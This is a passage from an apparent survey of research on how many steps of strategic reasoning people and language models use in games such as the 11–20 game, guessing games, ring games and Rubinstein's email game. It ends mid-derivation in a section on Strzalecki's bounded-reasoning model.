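### The same person in different games

The overall spread of levels is more stable than any one person's level. Zhao's *Essays on Strategic Sophistication* (2021) reviews several studies that measured the same people more than once. Georganas, Healy and Weber gave participants four undercutting games, which resemble the 11–20 game, and six two-person guessing games. People's levels were somewhat consistent among the undercutting games, but their levels in one family of games did not correlate with their levels in the other. Rasooly found a similar result with all-pay auctions. Stahl and Wilson had earlier found more stability, classing 35 of 48 people as stable across twelve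 games, though Zhao notes that their criterion was fairly lenient.

Another test asks people to play against themselves. Fragiadakis and colleagues had participants make guesses in a series of two-person games, then asked them to repeat those guesses and to best-respond to them. Someone following a rule should be able to do both. But among the people who could repeat their guesses, only 40 per cent fitted a rule researchers had described. The other 60 per cent apparently had a consistent method that nobody has identified, and a level-k estimate would mislabel them.

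So a designer can't screen participants with one game and count on the same depth of reasoning in another. In Zhao's own experiment, which used 18 guessing games, the same person's level of reasoning rose or fell with the circumstances.

### Following a chain of thoughts in a story

Psychologists have measured a related skill by telling people stories about several characters and asking them to judge statements such as "Anna thinks that Ben believes that Carla wants to leave". Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) found that adults coped well with up to four such layers and made far more mistakes at the fifth. O'Grady and colleagues (2015) used both written and acted scenes and found that people could follow at least seven layers. Participants did better when they watched the characters interact than when a narrator stated the layers.

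People can follow seven layers of beliefs in a story, far more than they need to win a guessing game, but they rarely use more than two or three when they play one. The storyteller has already decided what each character thinks, so the listener only has to keep track of it and recognise a correct statement. A player has to come up with the beliefs, calculate the best response at each layer, and judge whether real opponents would do the same. Story tests therefore give a rough upper limit on the depth of reasoning a mechanism could rely on.

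### Outside the laboratory

Field evidence is scarcer, because researchers seldom know what players believe or even what the best choice would have been. An unusually clean case is a Swedish lottery in which roughly 50,000 people a day picked a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and the prize went to the lowest number that only one person had picked. Östling, Wang, Chou and Camerer (2011) worked out the equilibrium and compared it with seven weeks of entries. At first, players chose low numbers more often than in equilibrium. A cognitive hierarchy model can partly explain this, because someone who expects the others to pick at random thinks a low number has a good chance of being unique. Over the seven weeks, choices moved closer to equilibrium, although probably few players ever calculated it.

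Firms also differ in how many steps they take. Hortaçsu, Luco, Puller and Zhu (2019) studied electricity producers bidding to supply power in Texas. They estimated each firm's costs and, from those, the bids that would have earned it the most. Large producers bid fairly close to the equilibrium, while some small ones stayed far from it year after year. Using a cognitive hierarchy model, they estimated higher levels of reasoning for larger firms. The difference may come from things that go with size, such as a well-staffed trading desk or more money at stake in each bid.

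According to Gill and Rosokha, Han and colleagues (2026) gave petrol station managers a variant of the 11–20 game and also looked at their stations' prices. Managers with higher cognitive skill charged more. Han and colleagues suggest that a level-1 manager cuts prices to win customers, while a level-2 manager expects the station across the road to cut its prices in return, so doesn't cut them.

### What experience changes

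After each round, Nagel's participants saw all the guesses and the winning number, and their guesses moved quickly toward equilibrium. In one session with p = 1/2, the median went from 17 to 7, then 3, then 2. Guesses can fall like this without deeper reasoning, because players in the second round can start from the first round's average, which is a better starting point than 50. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average, two steps remained the most common depth overall in every round.

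The following table gives the shares for the sessions with p = 2/3.

| Steps from the previous average | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a guess above the average | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| One | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| Two | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Three | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| More than three | 7% | 1% | 7% |

The shallowest players mostly caught up, and three steps became more common, but hardly anyone went further. With p = 1/2, a fifth of the guesses in the last round implied more than three steps, but by then the averages were so low that the steps lay very close together. Nagel thinks a simpler kind of learning explains the changes better than increasing depth does. Players look back at how far the winning number was below the previous average. Those who guessed too high go further below the average next time, and those who guessed too low stay closer to it. About 73 per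 cent of the adjustments fitted this rule.

Repetition can bring people to an equilibrium they would never have reached by reasoning. The clearest example is the version with p = 4/3, where the best guess was 100 from the second round on, and 68 per cent of players chose it by the fourth.

Gill and Rosokha found a clearer increase in depth of reasoning in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the 394 students played 25 times with changing partners. They classed students as level 1 or level 2 only if both their beliefs and their choices were close to what that level predicts, with a tolerance of about 11 per cent of the possible payoff.

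| Consistent with | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The students' beliefs moved in the same direction. In the first game, 187 of them belonged to groups that thought all ten strategies about equally likely, as a level-1 player does. By the last game, 113 did. Gill and Rosokha didn't look for levels above 2, because they thought it implausible that people would do such hard calculations with ten strategies, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone went further. The share of students who fitted neither level didn't shrink with practice.

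In this game, deeper reasoning didn't make people more selfish. When cooperation paid little, 84 per cent of the level-2 players chose to always defect in the first game, because they expected others to defect. When it paid well, none chose a strategy that defects first. They had worked out that a level-1 player would now want to cooperate, so they cooperated too.

### Which level language models show unprompted

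Researchers have tested language models on many of the same games, and the results depend heavily on the model and on what it is told. For *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-max. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Pairs of models played 15 small games for 30 rounds each. Four games were familiar types, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and eleven had random payoffs. Liu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of levels to the choices.

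The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in a level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 in a cognitive hierarchy fit. Their ranking depended on the method. Llama 3.1 came first by one method and a distant third by the other, behind GPT-4o and Gemini. Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised every average, with DeepSeek's rising from 0.66 to 1.46 in the level-k fit. A short conversation with a second copy of the same model, acting as an adviser, lowered the average for every model except DeepSeek. GPT-4o's average fell from 1.10 to 0.60.

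These numbers look close to human ones, but the games are too small to measure much depth. If there are only two actions, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 can't all choose different ones. Liu and colleagues stopped at level 3 because adding higher levels barely improved the fit, but that may be due more to the small games than to the models.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has attached to a category of game, rather than working one out from the particular game. Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and varied settings such as the randomness of the output. One game was the two-thirds guessing game. The other was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide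 how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player does better by keeping the tokens.

People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back, by 0.91 tokens a round in Teo's comparison data. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The evidence for retrieval by category is that the largest model's contributions changed with the type of game but rarely with its position in the game. When Teo described the game as having no fixed end, the model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more than when the game had one, as theory would suggest. But when the instructions identified the final round, where a player has nothing left to gain from cooperating, the model almost always contributed as before.

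That is narrow evidence for a general claim, because the effect appeared only in the largest model of one older family and willingness to cooperate isn't a direct measure of levels. Teo also acknowledges a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which stronger models do stop cooperating in the last round. In the guessing game, guesses mostly fell with model size among the smaller models, but the largest model guessed 44.4 almost every time. That is less than one full step down from 50, the starting point Teo uses. It is also about 100 × (2/3)², the result of two steps from 100, so we can't tell how many steps the model took without knowing where it started.

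Stronger models reason through more steps than people usually do. Teo cites Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models guessed around 18 in guessing games where people averaged 37. Zhang and Sarkar report that Kader and Lee (2024) used Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games to test models trained for reasoning, and found a depth of about three, compared with less than two for people. Greater depth isn't always an advantage. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions the best guess was about 25, so a player who guessed 18 would have overestimated how many steps the others took.

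### Language models tested to depth 10

Zhang and Sarkar separated the ability to carry out many steps from the ability to judge how many are needed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B in four games built so that each level of reasoning leads to a different action. The games were their five-player ring, an 11–20 game with different numbers, an all-pay auction and a bargaining game in which two players each claim part of 20. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct reply took one to ten steps.

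In one condition, the models received a description of how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, they could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the level. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models. For the second condition, it uses the least noisy past choices.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past choices |
|---|---|---|
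| Modified 11–20 | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Bargaining | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

When the level was described, three of the four models answered correctly most of the time, at depths that no experiment has found people using. Gemma 4 began to fail only at nine and ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in each game, but it was within one step of the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time. Beyond level 4 it regularly stopped one step early, though Zhang and Sarkar checked the chains of best responses it wrote out and found the individual steps correct.

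Inferring the level was much harder. In the all-pay auction most errors were a single step, while in the bargaining game the models were far off. Against an opponent who doesn't reason at all, one best response is enough, but the models tended to go several steps further, even when they had correctly predicted what the opponent would do. When the right answer was the lowest possible request, ten steps down, they often went back to the highest one. All four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 per cent in those trials and 19 per cent in the rest, though it wrote such a statement in only 6 per cent of trials.

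A model that plays against people usually isn't told how far they reason. Its play may improve with a longer record of past rounds even if it understands its opponents no better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and Qwen3-Plus. Fifty copies of a model each decided whether to join a project whose value rose with the number who joined. The announced cost changed from round to round, and the equilibrium number of participants depended only on the current cost, so a reasoner who knows the rules doesn't need the history.

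The history still helped a great deal when costs rose steadily. In the version where the others' decisions mattered less, three rounds of history cut GPT-5's typical distance from equilibrium from about 6 participants to fewer than 1. When costs jumped up and down and the others' decisions mattered more, the distance fell only from 19 to 14. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly extending trends, but history also helped a great deal in a second irregular sequence, which had no steady trend to extend. There, again with the others' decisions mattering less, three rounds reduced the distance from 17 to 3.

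## Whether ability, beliefs about others or effort sets the limit

A player who asks for 18 in the 11–20 game seems to have stopped after two steps of reasoning, but we can't tell why from her choice alone. Perhaps a third step didn't occur to her, or it did but she had no use for it because she expected the other player to ask for 19. She may also have felt that a few shekels weren't worth any more thought.

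If a player can or will take at most c steps of reasoning and expects the other player to take b, the depth she shows is the smaller of c and b + 1. Someone with c = 2 who expects a very deep opponent shows two steps, and so does someone with c = 5 who expects the opponent to take only one. Low ability and low effort both reduce c, so they are especially hard to tell apart. Asking people what they believe may not settle the matter because, as Friedenberg and Kneeland point out in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (2023), the question itself may prompt people to reason further than they otherwise would.

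A designer needs to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different remedy. If participants stop because they expect naive opponents, they will probably reason further in a market of professionals. If they have reached the limit of their ability, news about their opponents won't help, but a clearer layout or a mechanism with fewer steps might. If they are saving effort, they should reason further when more money is at stake, and laboratory games with small prizes will understate how far bidders reason in a large auction.

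### Letting an opponent see the move

In *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, Jin (2018) separated ability from beliefs by changing the order of moves in Kneeland's four-player ring game, where players reason backward from player 4's dominant action. A person who chooses correctly in positions 4 and 3 but not in position 2 counts as level 2. She may have failed in position 2 because she couldn't follow the reasoning, or because she followed it but doubted that player 3 would.

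In the sequential version, player 3 moves last and sees what the others chose. In one of these games, player 4's dominant action is b. Player 3's best reply to b is c, which earns 40 rather than at most 32, and player 2's best reply to c is a, which earns 26 rather than at most 14. Because player 3 sees player 4's move, player 2 doesn't have to trust player 3 to predict it. She only has to believe that player 4 will take the dominant action and that player 3 will choose the best reply. A level-2 player already believes that others are rational to this degree. Jin therefore concludes that a level-2 player who still chooses wrongly is limited by her ability, while one who now chooses correctly was limited by her beliefs about player 3. Jin uses another pair of games, in which player 2 moves last, to test level-3 players in the same way.

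Jin had enough data to classify 179 people, of whom 89 were at level 2 or 3 in the simultaneous games.

| Level in simultaneous games | People | Limited by ability | Limited by beliefs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin reports that ability limited more than half of these people. The share was 53 per cent of the 77 who fitted one of the two explanations, but 46 per cent of all 89.

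The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short questions with tempting wrong answers. At level 2, those limited by their beliefs about others scored much better than those limited by ability, which supports the classification. At level 3, the difference was not significant.

Ability here means understanding how the players' choices depend on each other and finding the best responses. It doesn't include imagining what someone else is thinking. A person might see how player 3 will react to a visible move but struggle to imagine what player 3 expects when everyone moves at once. Jin's test would classify this person as limited by beliefs about others, so it may undercount people with limited ability if ability includes imagining what others think.

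### Thinking about opponents who may not be rational

Friedenberg and Kneeland looked for people who can think about an opponent's reasoning but aren't sure that the opponent is rational. They call a player strategic if she has any method for choosing, sensible or not. A rational player is strategic, but so is someone who always picks a row containing her lucky number. A person's rationality bound is their order of rationality, and their strategic bound is the same count with "strategic" in place of "rational". The strategic bound can't be lower than the rationality bound. If it is higher, the person was able to reason about the opponent beyond their rationality bound, so something other than ability set that bound.

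A two-player example shows how choices can reveal the gap. Player 1 faces the same payoffs in two games, but with the actions relabelled, so that her dominant action is a in the first game and d in the second. If she instead follows her lucky number, 6, she chooses c and then a. Player 2's own payoffs are identical in both games, and his choices depend on how he thinks about her:

- If he thinks she has no method at all, he has no reason to expect her behaviour to change, so he chooses the same action twice.
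- If he is certain that she is rational, he chooses b and then a.
- If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is rational and a 20 per cent chance that she follows her lucky number, he chooses d and then a.

He chooses d in the last case as a hedge. Against a rational player 1, b earns him 16 and d earns 14, but if she follows her lucky number, b earns 2 and d earns 20. On average he gets 15.2 from d and 13.2 from b. By changing his action between games, he shows that he is thinking about her payoffs, and by choosing d he shows that he isn't certain she is rational.

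In an experiment with ring games built on this principle, Friedenberg and Kneeland found that at least 60 per cent of participants had a strategic bound above their rationality bound. The estimate is cautious because they assigned each person the highest rationality bound and the lowest strategic bound consistent with that person's choices. People with a gap between the two bounds also earned more on average than those without one, so their doubts about the other players may have been well founded.

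Friedenberg and Kneeland's method assumes that every choice is a best response to some belief, so someone who trusted the opponent to be rational but made a mistake in working out the reply could look like a doubter. However, the choices of 88 per cent of participants fitted a model in which an opponent is either rational or picks the action with the largest possible payoff, the best worst case or the highest total payoff. Careless mistakes alone would probably not fit this model so well.

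A person with a gap may still reach the limit of their ability a little further on. For example, someone who can reason about one opponent's methods might be unable to work out what that opponent thinks of a third player. The 60 per cent figure shows that ability didn't determine where these people stopped assuming rationality, but it doesn't measure how far they could have reasoned.

### Changing the opponent

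If beliefs about others set the limit, people should reason further when they expect their opponent to do so. Agranov and colleagues (2012) had participants play against one another, against graduate students in economics, or against players who chose at random. Chen and colleagues cite this experiment among several in which people adjusted their play to what they knew about their opponents. One step of reasoning is the right depth against random players, so a low level in that condition doesn't show how far a person can reason.

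Not everyone makes this adjustment. Jin reports that Gill and Prowse ran repeated guessing games in which people with high scores on a cognitive test responded to their opponents' scores, while people with low scores did not. We would expect this if beliefs limit the first group and ability limits the second. Jin also cites an experiment in which Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked people to state their beliefs about their opponent. Most choices were one step shallower than the stated beliefs called for, which beliefs alone can't explain.

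People who are told that their opponents are economists still have to guess how deeply economists think. Chen and colleagues instead used computer opponents and told participants how the computers reasoned. The description said that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant does the same, and believe that every participant believes this of the computers. Students in Taiwan played ring games and two-person guessing games against the computers, and also against choices that other students had made earlier. Their decisions could not affect another person's earnings in either case, so kindness gave them no reason to choose differently.

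Of 293 students, 249 showed at least as high an order of rationality against the robots as against the human choices. In the guessing games, 30 per cent reached the highest category against robots, compared with 16 per cent against people. Beliefs about others had clearly limited some of them. But even against robots, which they knew would not make mistakes, about 70 per cent fell short of third-order rationality across the two kinds of game.

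The robots' description might have taught some students how to solve the games, and its nested sentences might have confused others. Another experiment removed the opponent. Chen and colleagues report that Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had each participant choose both numbers in a two-person guessing game and collect both players' earnings. Nobody else's reasoning matters in this version, yet 69 per cent of participants didn't find the best pair of numbers, zero and zero. This is some of the strongest evidence that ability, or the effort people are willing to make, limits their reasoning.

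### Whether the ability and belief results conflict

The headline figures from Jin and from Friedenberg and Kneeland could both be true of the same population, because they describe different groups. Jin tested for limited ability only at levels 2 and 3, and found that 41 of the 179 people in the analysis (23 per cent) had reached their limit. Friedenberg and Kneeland's 60 per cent is a share of all their participants.

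The two studies also define ability differently. Jin requires people to find the right answer, while Friedenberg and Kneeland require only that they form some theory of what the opponent is doing. A person who notices that an opponent's payoffs have changed but can't work out a chain of best responses could be limited by ability in Jin's sense but not in theirs.

A more serious tension concerns what people believe when a move is visible. Jin assumes that a level-2 player trusts player 3 to choose the best reply to player 4's move. But if Friedenberg and Kneeland are right, many people allow for opponents who follow a rule of thumb. Suppose someone in position 2 of the sequential game expects player 3 to ignore player 4's move and choose the action with the highest total payoff. In the game described above, that action is b, and the best reply to it is c instead of a. This person has reasoned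 correctly from an unusual belief, but Jin would class her as limited by ability.

Such people are probably a minority of Jin's ability group. They had already trusted player 4 to recognise a dominant action, and choosing the best reply to a visible move is about as easy. The ability group's low test scores at level 2 also suggest that its members had real difficulty with the reasoning. The case is weaker at level 3, where the scores didn't differ significantly. The most plausible reading of all these experiments is that ability limits some people's depth of reasoning and beliefs about others limit the rest, in proportions that depend on the game and the participants.

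### When another step isn't worth the effort

Effort gives a reason for people to stop even when they could go on and expect a deep opponent. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat each step as something a person buys. Let c(k) be the mental cost of the k-th step and v(k) its value. The person takes the step if

v(k) ≥ c(k)

and stops at the first step that fails this test. The cost depends on the person and the type of game, and the value depends on the payoffs. A person can't know what a step will reveal before taking it, so Alaoui and Penta relate its value to the most that a better choice could add. For a player who is about to ask for 19 in the 11–20 game, one possibility is that the other player will ask for 19 too. Asking for 18 would then earn 38 shekels instead of 19. If the bonus were 80 shekels instead of 20, the gain would be 79.

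The stopping point is an upper limit on the depth a person shows. Someone who has thought through four steps but believes the opponent stopped at one will act on only two. The model therefore predicts that behaviour changes with the stakes and the opponent.

Alaoui and Penta tested both predictions with a version of the 11–20 game that added a small bonus for matching the other player's request. They described the opponent as a student of the humanities or of mathematics and science, or as someone with a high or low test score. In another condition, they raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 to 80. People asked for less when this bonus was larger, as they would if they had reasoned further, and their requests also changed with the description of the opponent.

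However, a larger bonus can change choices without any extra thought. Suppose a player has worked out that 17 is the reply to 18, but isn't sure the other player will ask for 18. In the original game, asking for 17 beats the safe 20 only if the chance of meeting an 18 is above 15 per cent. With a bonus of 80, the chance only has to be above 3.75 per cent. Some players may therefore have asked for less because the risk had become worth taking.

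Explaining a game makes it easier to reason about without changing the payoff. Chen and colleagues report that Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) explained the equilibrium strategy to participants, who then moved to higher levels. So at least some of them had been able to use more steps but hadn't found them unaided. In the cost-benefit model, an absolute limit of ability is a step so difficult that no realistic prize would make it worth taking. Researchers can't distinguish such a limit from reluctance to make the effort unless they vary the stakes or the difficulty. In Jin's sequential games too, some of the people who failed might have succeeded for a larger prize.

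### When deeper reasoning cannot pay

Reasoning beyond some depth can be useless even when it takes no effort. Russian researchers have studied this in work on reflexive games, where "reflexion" means reasoning about other people's reasoning and a player's reflexion rank corresponds roughly to a level. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, distinguish reasoning about what others know from reasoning about how others decide. For the second kind, they ask how much depth is useful to a principal, someone who wants to steer a group by influencing how deeply its members reason. The maximal rational rank is the smallest m for which the principal can achieve the best possible result when nobody reasons beyond rank m, so the principal gains nothing from members who reason further.

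Novikov reports that the maximal rational rank is two in two-person games that satisfy stationarity, a technical condition on how beliefs translate into actions. In those games, deeper beliefs add no outcomes that the principal could bring about. Laboratory experiments find a similar number, but Novikov notes that the theorem is a different kind of result. It is about when deeper reasoning is useless, and it would hold even if everyone could reason to any depth. It gives no guarantee for games that don't satisfy the condition.

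How much depth of reasoning is useful can depend on the opponent. In *Reflexive games in the linear Stackelberg duopoly models under incoincident reflexion ranks*, Geraskin (2020) found that when two firms compete, profits shift towards the one that reasons further. In Novikov's summary of this line of work, a firm of rank 0 takes its rival's output as fixed. A firm of rank 1 expects its rival to cut output by half a unit for every extra unit the firm produces. At rank 2 the expected cut is two thirds of a unit, and at rank r it is r/(r + 1).

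To put numbers on this, let the price be 120 minus total output and let production cost nothing. If a firm has rank r and its rival has rank s, the firm's profit works out at

(r + 1) × [120 / (r + s + 3)]²

| Firm's rank | Profit against a rank-0 rival | Profit against a rank-1 rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 1,728 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1,176 |

The firm does best exactly one rank above its rival. If it goes further, it overestimates how much the rival will cut back, produces too much and pushes the price down. If both firms move from rank 0 to rank 1, they also earn less, 1,152 each instead of 1,600. A manager who stops after one step may therefore be capable of a second and be right not to take it.

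### Whether depth is a stable trait

If ability were the main limit, people who reason deeply in one game should also do so in others. Georganas, Healy and Weber found no such link between undercutting games and guessing games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues compared more types of game in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2019). They had 229 engineering students in Madrid play ring games, guessing games, two-player games with four actions each, and a new type called e-ring games.

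Cerigioni and colleagues designed the e-ring game because they suspected that the layout of an ordinary ring game helps people find the next step of reasoning, since each payoff depends on only one other player. An e-ring game has two players who each receive one or two messages, and a player's payoffs depend on how many messages they received. Player 1 with two messages has a dominant action. Player 2 with two messages can use this to work out a best reply, but has to allow for the possibility that player 1 received only one. Player 1 with one message needs a third step, and player 2 with one message needs a fourth. The chain is as long as in the four-player ring, but each of the two middle positions now depends on two others, so the layout no longer shows players the order in which to reason.

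The layout seemed to matter. Cerigioni and colleagues picked out 36 students who had shown no more than first-order rationality in the four-action games and one of the guessing games. Six of them reached the fourth order in the ring games, but none did in the e-ring games. Students also did better in the e-ring games if they had played the ring games first, and worse in the ring games if they had played the harder e-ring games first.

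None of the 229 students had the same order of rationality in every type of game, and only 14 per cent stayed within two neighbouring orders. The correlation between students' orders was 0.67 for the two guessing games, 0.24 for the ring and e-ring games, and between 0.02 and 0.15 for every other pair. Students' rankings relative to one another also changed between games. For two students picked at random, there was only a 29 per cent chance that one ranked at least as high as the other in every type of game.

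Some of this instability comes from the measurements. Cerigioni and colleagues assigned each student the highest order that fitted their choices. In the two-thirds guessing game, any number below 20 counted as fourth-order, but many students who chose such numbers gave reasons like a birthday or a lucky number. When the researchers instead used the order each student showed most often, it had a correlation of 0.63 with results from the e-ring games. There may be an underlying trait, but a single game measures it badly.

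A stable ability could also look unstable if people's beliefs about their opponents change, and the robot experiment partly tested this. Against robots, 38 per cent of students showed the same order of rationality in the ring games and the guessing games. Chen and colleagues calculated that this was 6 percentage points more than expected if the two results were unrelated. Against human choices, the share did not differ significantly from chance. Controlling beliefs therefore made people more consistent, but most still changed order between the two types of game.

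The consistent students were mainly at the two ends of the scale. Of the 74 who always chose the equilibrium action in the ring games against robots, 66 per cent did the same in the guessing games. Against human choices, only 38 per cent did. Most students who showed second-order rationality in the ring games dropped to the first order in the guessing games, and nobody showed exactly third-order rationality in both.

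Chen and colleagues then tried a cruder classification, which distinguished only people who choose at random, people who avoid dominated actions and people who play the equilibrium. It predicted behaviour in the guessing games better than the finer classification by order of rationality did. Many people who appear to reason two or three steps may just be avoiding obviously bad choices, not reasoning the same number of steps from one game to the next.

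## How remote beliefs can overturn a theoretical prediction

Few people in these experiments reasoned through more than three or four steps, but in some games the standard prediction depends on far higher orders of belief. The best-known example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game.

### The email game

Two generals, Ann and Bob, decide separately whether to attack a common enemy, who is equally likely to be strong or weak. In the version in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), each general gets 1 if both attack a weak enemy. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 2, and one who holds back gets 0. If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, both attacking and both holding back would be equilibria.

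Only Ann learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, her computer emails Bob's. His computer sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has probability ε of being lost. The generals can't influence the exchange. Each sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, and then decides.

Suppose ε is 10 per cent. When the enemy is weak, the computers send ten messages on average, and every message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. After the first, Bob knows that the enemy is weak. After the second, Ann knows that he knows. Yet neither general should ever attack:

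1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, she knows the enemy is strong and holds back.
2. If Bob has received nothing, either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message went missing. The chance that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + ε), or 91 per cent. Even if Ann would attack a weak enemy, attacking earns Bob 0.09 × 1 − 0.91 × 2 = −1.73 on average, so he holds back.
3. If Ann has sent one message and heard nothing, either her message or Bob's confirmation went missing. Her own message is the likelier one, with probability 1/(2 − ε), or 53 per cent, because his could go missing only if hers arrived. If hers did go missing, Bob has received nothing and holds back. Attacking therefore earns her at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58.
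4. If Bob has received one message and then heard nothing, he faces the same odds. There is a 53 per cent chance that his confirmation went missing, which leaves Ann in the position of step 3, where she holds back. So he holds back too.

The last step of the argument can be repeated indefinitely. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because the expected payoff from attacking is at most 1 − 3/(2 − ε), which is below −0.5 however small the chance ε that a message is lost.

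Each further message also adds a round of iterated dominance. If Ann has sent n messages, ruling out an attack takes 2n rounds, so once she has sent ten, the prediction requires twentieth-order rationality. Rubinstein found the result paradoxical and suggested, in a passage Strzalecki quotes, that the trouble lies in the method of proof, since "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

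### The structure theorem

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz showed that remote beliefs can overturn a prediction in almost any game with several plausible outcomes, as they do in the email game. They begin with a variant of that game in which each general earns θ if both attack, a general who attacks alone earns θ − 1, and one who holds back earns 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, both generals may attack or both may hold back.

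Suppose the computers exchange messages only when θ is 0.4, and half of all messages go missing. If the other possible value of θ is −0.4, Ann should not attack when she sees that value, and the induction above leads every general to hold back. If the other possible value is instead 1.2, Ann should attack when she sees it, even if she is alone, and a similar induction leads every general to attack. A general who has had no reply to their last message thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it went missing, in which case the other general is one step earlier in the induction and attacks. Attacking therefore earns at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07, so this general attacks too.

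After a long exchange, Ann's beliefs are the same in both cases up to a very high order. She knows that θ is 0.4, knows that Bob knows it, knows that he knows she knows it, and so on. The cases differ only in what someone at the end of this chain considers possible, yet Ann must hold back in one and attack in the other.

To state the general result, let t be a player's type, which stands for a whole belief hierarchy, and let S∞[t] be the set of actions that survive every round of iterated dominance for that type. Economists call these actions rationalizable. The theorem needs a richness condition, under which every action is strictly dominant in some conceivable situation. For each player i and action aᵢ, there must be a value θ* at which

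uᵢ(θ*, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(θ*, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every other action a′ᵢ and everything the others might do, a₋ᵢ.

Then for any type t from a model with finitely many types, and any action a in S∞[t], there is a sequence of types t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that

tₘ → t, and S∞[tₘ] = {a} for every m.

The arrow means that beliefs at each order converge to those of t. For any action that is rationalizable for t and any number k, there is a type whose first k orders of belief are almost exactly those of t but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The small changes at low orders are needed only to break ties, so if the action is a strict best reply throughout, the first k orders can stay exactly as they were.

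The proof builds a chain like the one in the email game. Suppose attacking is Ann's unique best reply to some belief about θ and about what Bob will do. In that belief, the proof replaces each Bob who attacks with one who is certain that attacking is dominant, and each Bob who holds back with one who is certain that holding back is dominant. The richness condition guarantees that such Bobs are conceivable. Ann's belief about θ hasn't changed, but she can now predict each Bob's action with certainty, so only attacking survives the second round of elimination. The proof then gives Bob beliefs about this altered Ann, which moves the change up to the next order, and it repeats the step for higher orders.

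Checking more orders of belief, say five instead of three, therefore doesn't help a designer tell which of several rationalizable outcomes will occur. Economists often choose among these outcomes with a further criterion, such as picking the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a prediction obtained this way remains valid under small errors about beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, in which case the further criterion was unnecessary. But if a mechanism leaves each participant only one rationalizable action, small errors about beliefs don't overturn the prediction.

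The richness condition is strong. In an ordinary auction where losers pay nothing, two losing bids earn the same, so no bid is strictly better than every other bid whatever the rivals do. For the theorem to apply directly, participants must suspect that someone, somewhere in the chain of beliefs, has motives unrelated to the object and the price. Penta (2013) argues that this test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings because it drops all common knowledge about payoffs. Dropping the condition doesn't remove the problem, though. Heifetz and Kets (2018) report in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* that Penta and others have extended the main findings to games that don't satisfy it.

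The result also depends on what counts as a small error. In the case where everyone attacks, the probability that θ was 0.4 was only one half before the messages began. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required this initial probability to be close to 1. Under their definition, the generals must hold back in some nearby models, but there is none in which they must attack. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this approach suits situations where participants receive their information through a process that everyone understands. Their own analysis is meant for situations without such a process, where people simply arrive with their beliefs.

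### The step at which the induction breaks

If Ann thinks Bob may not have followed the argument, the email game can turn out differently. Strzalecki describes each player by a limit on their reasoning and a belief about the other player's limit, which they always assume is lower than their own. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are special cases of this model.

The induction can break at step 3. Ann has sent one message and heard nothing, and she should hold back if she is sure that a Bob who received nothing would do so. A level-0 Bob would attack, however. If she thinks Bob would hold back with probability q, and would attack if he had received her message, attacking earns her

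1 − 3q/(2 − ε).

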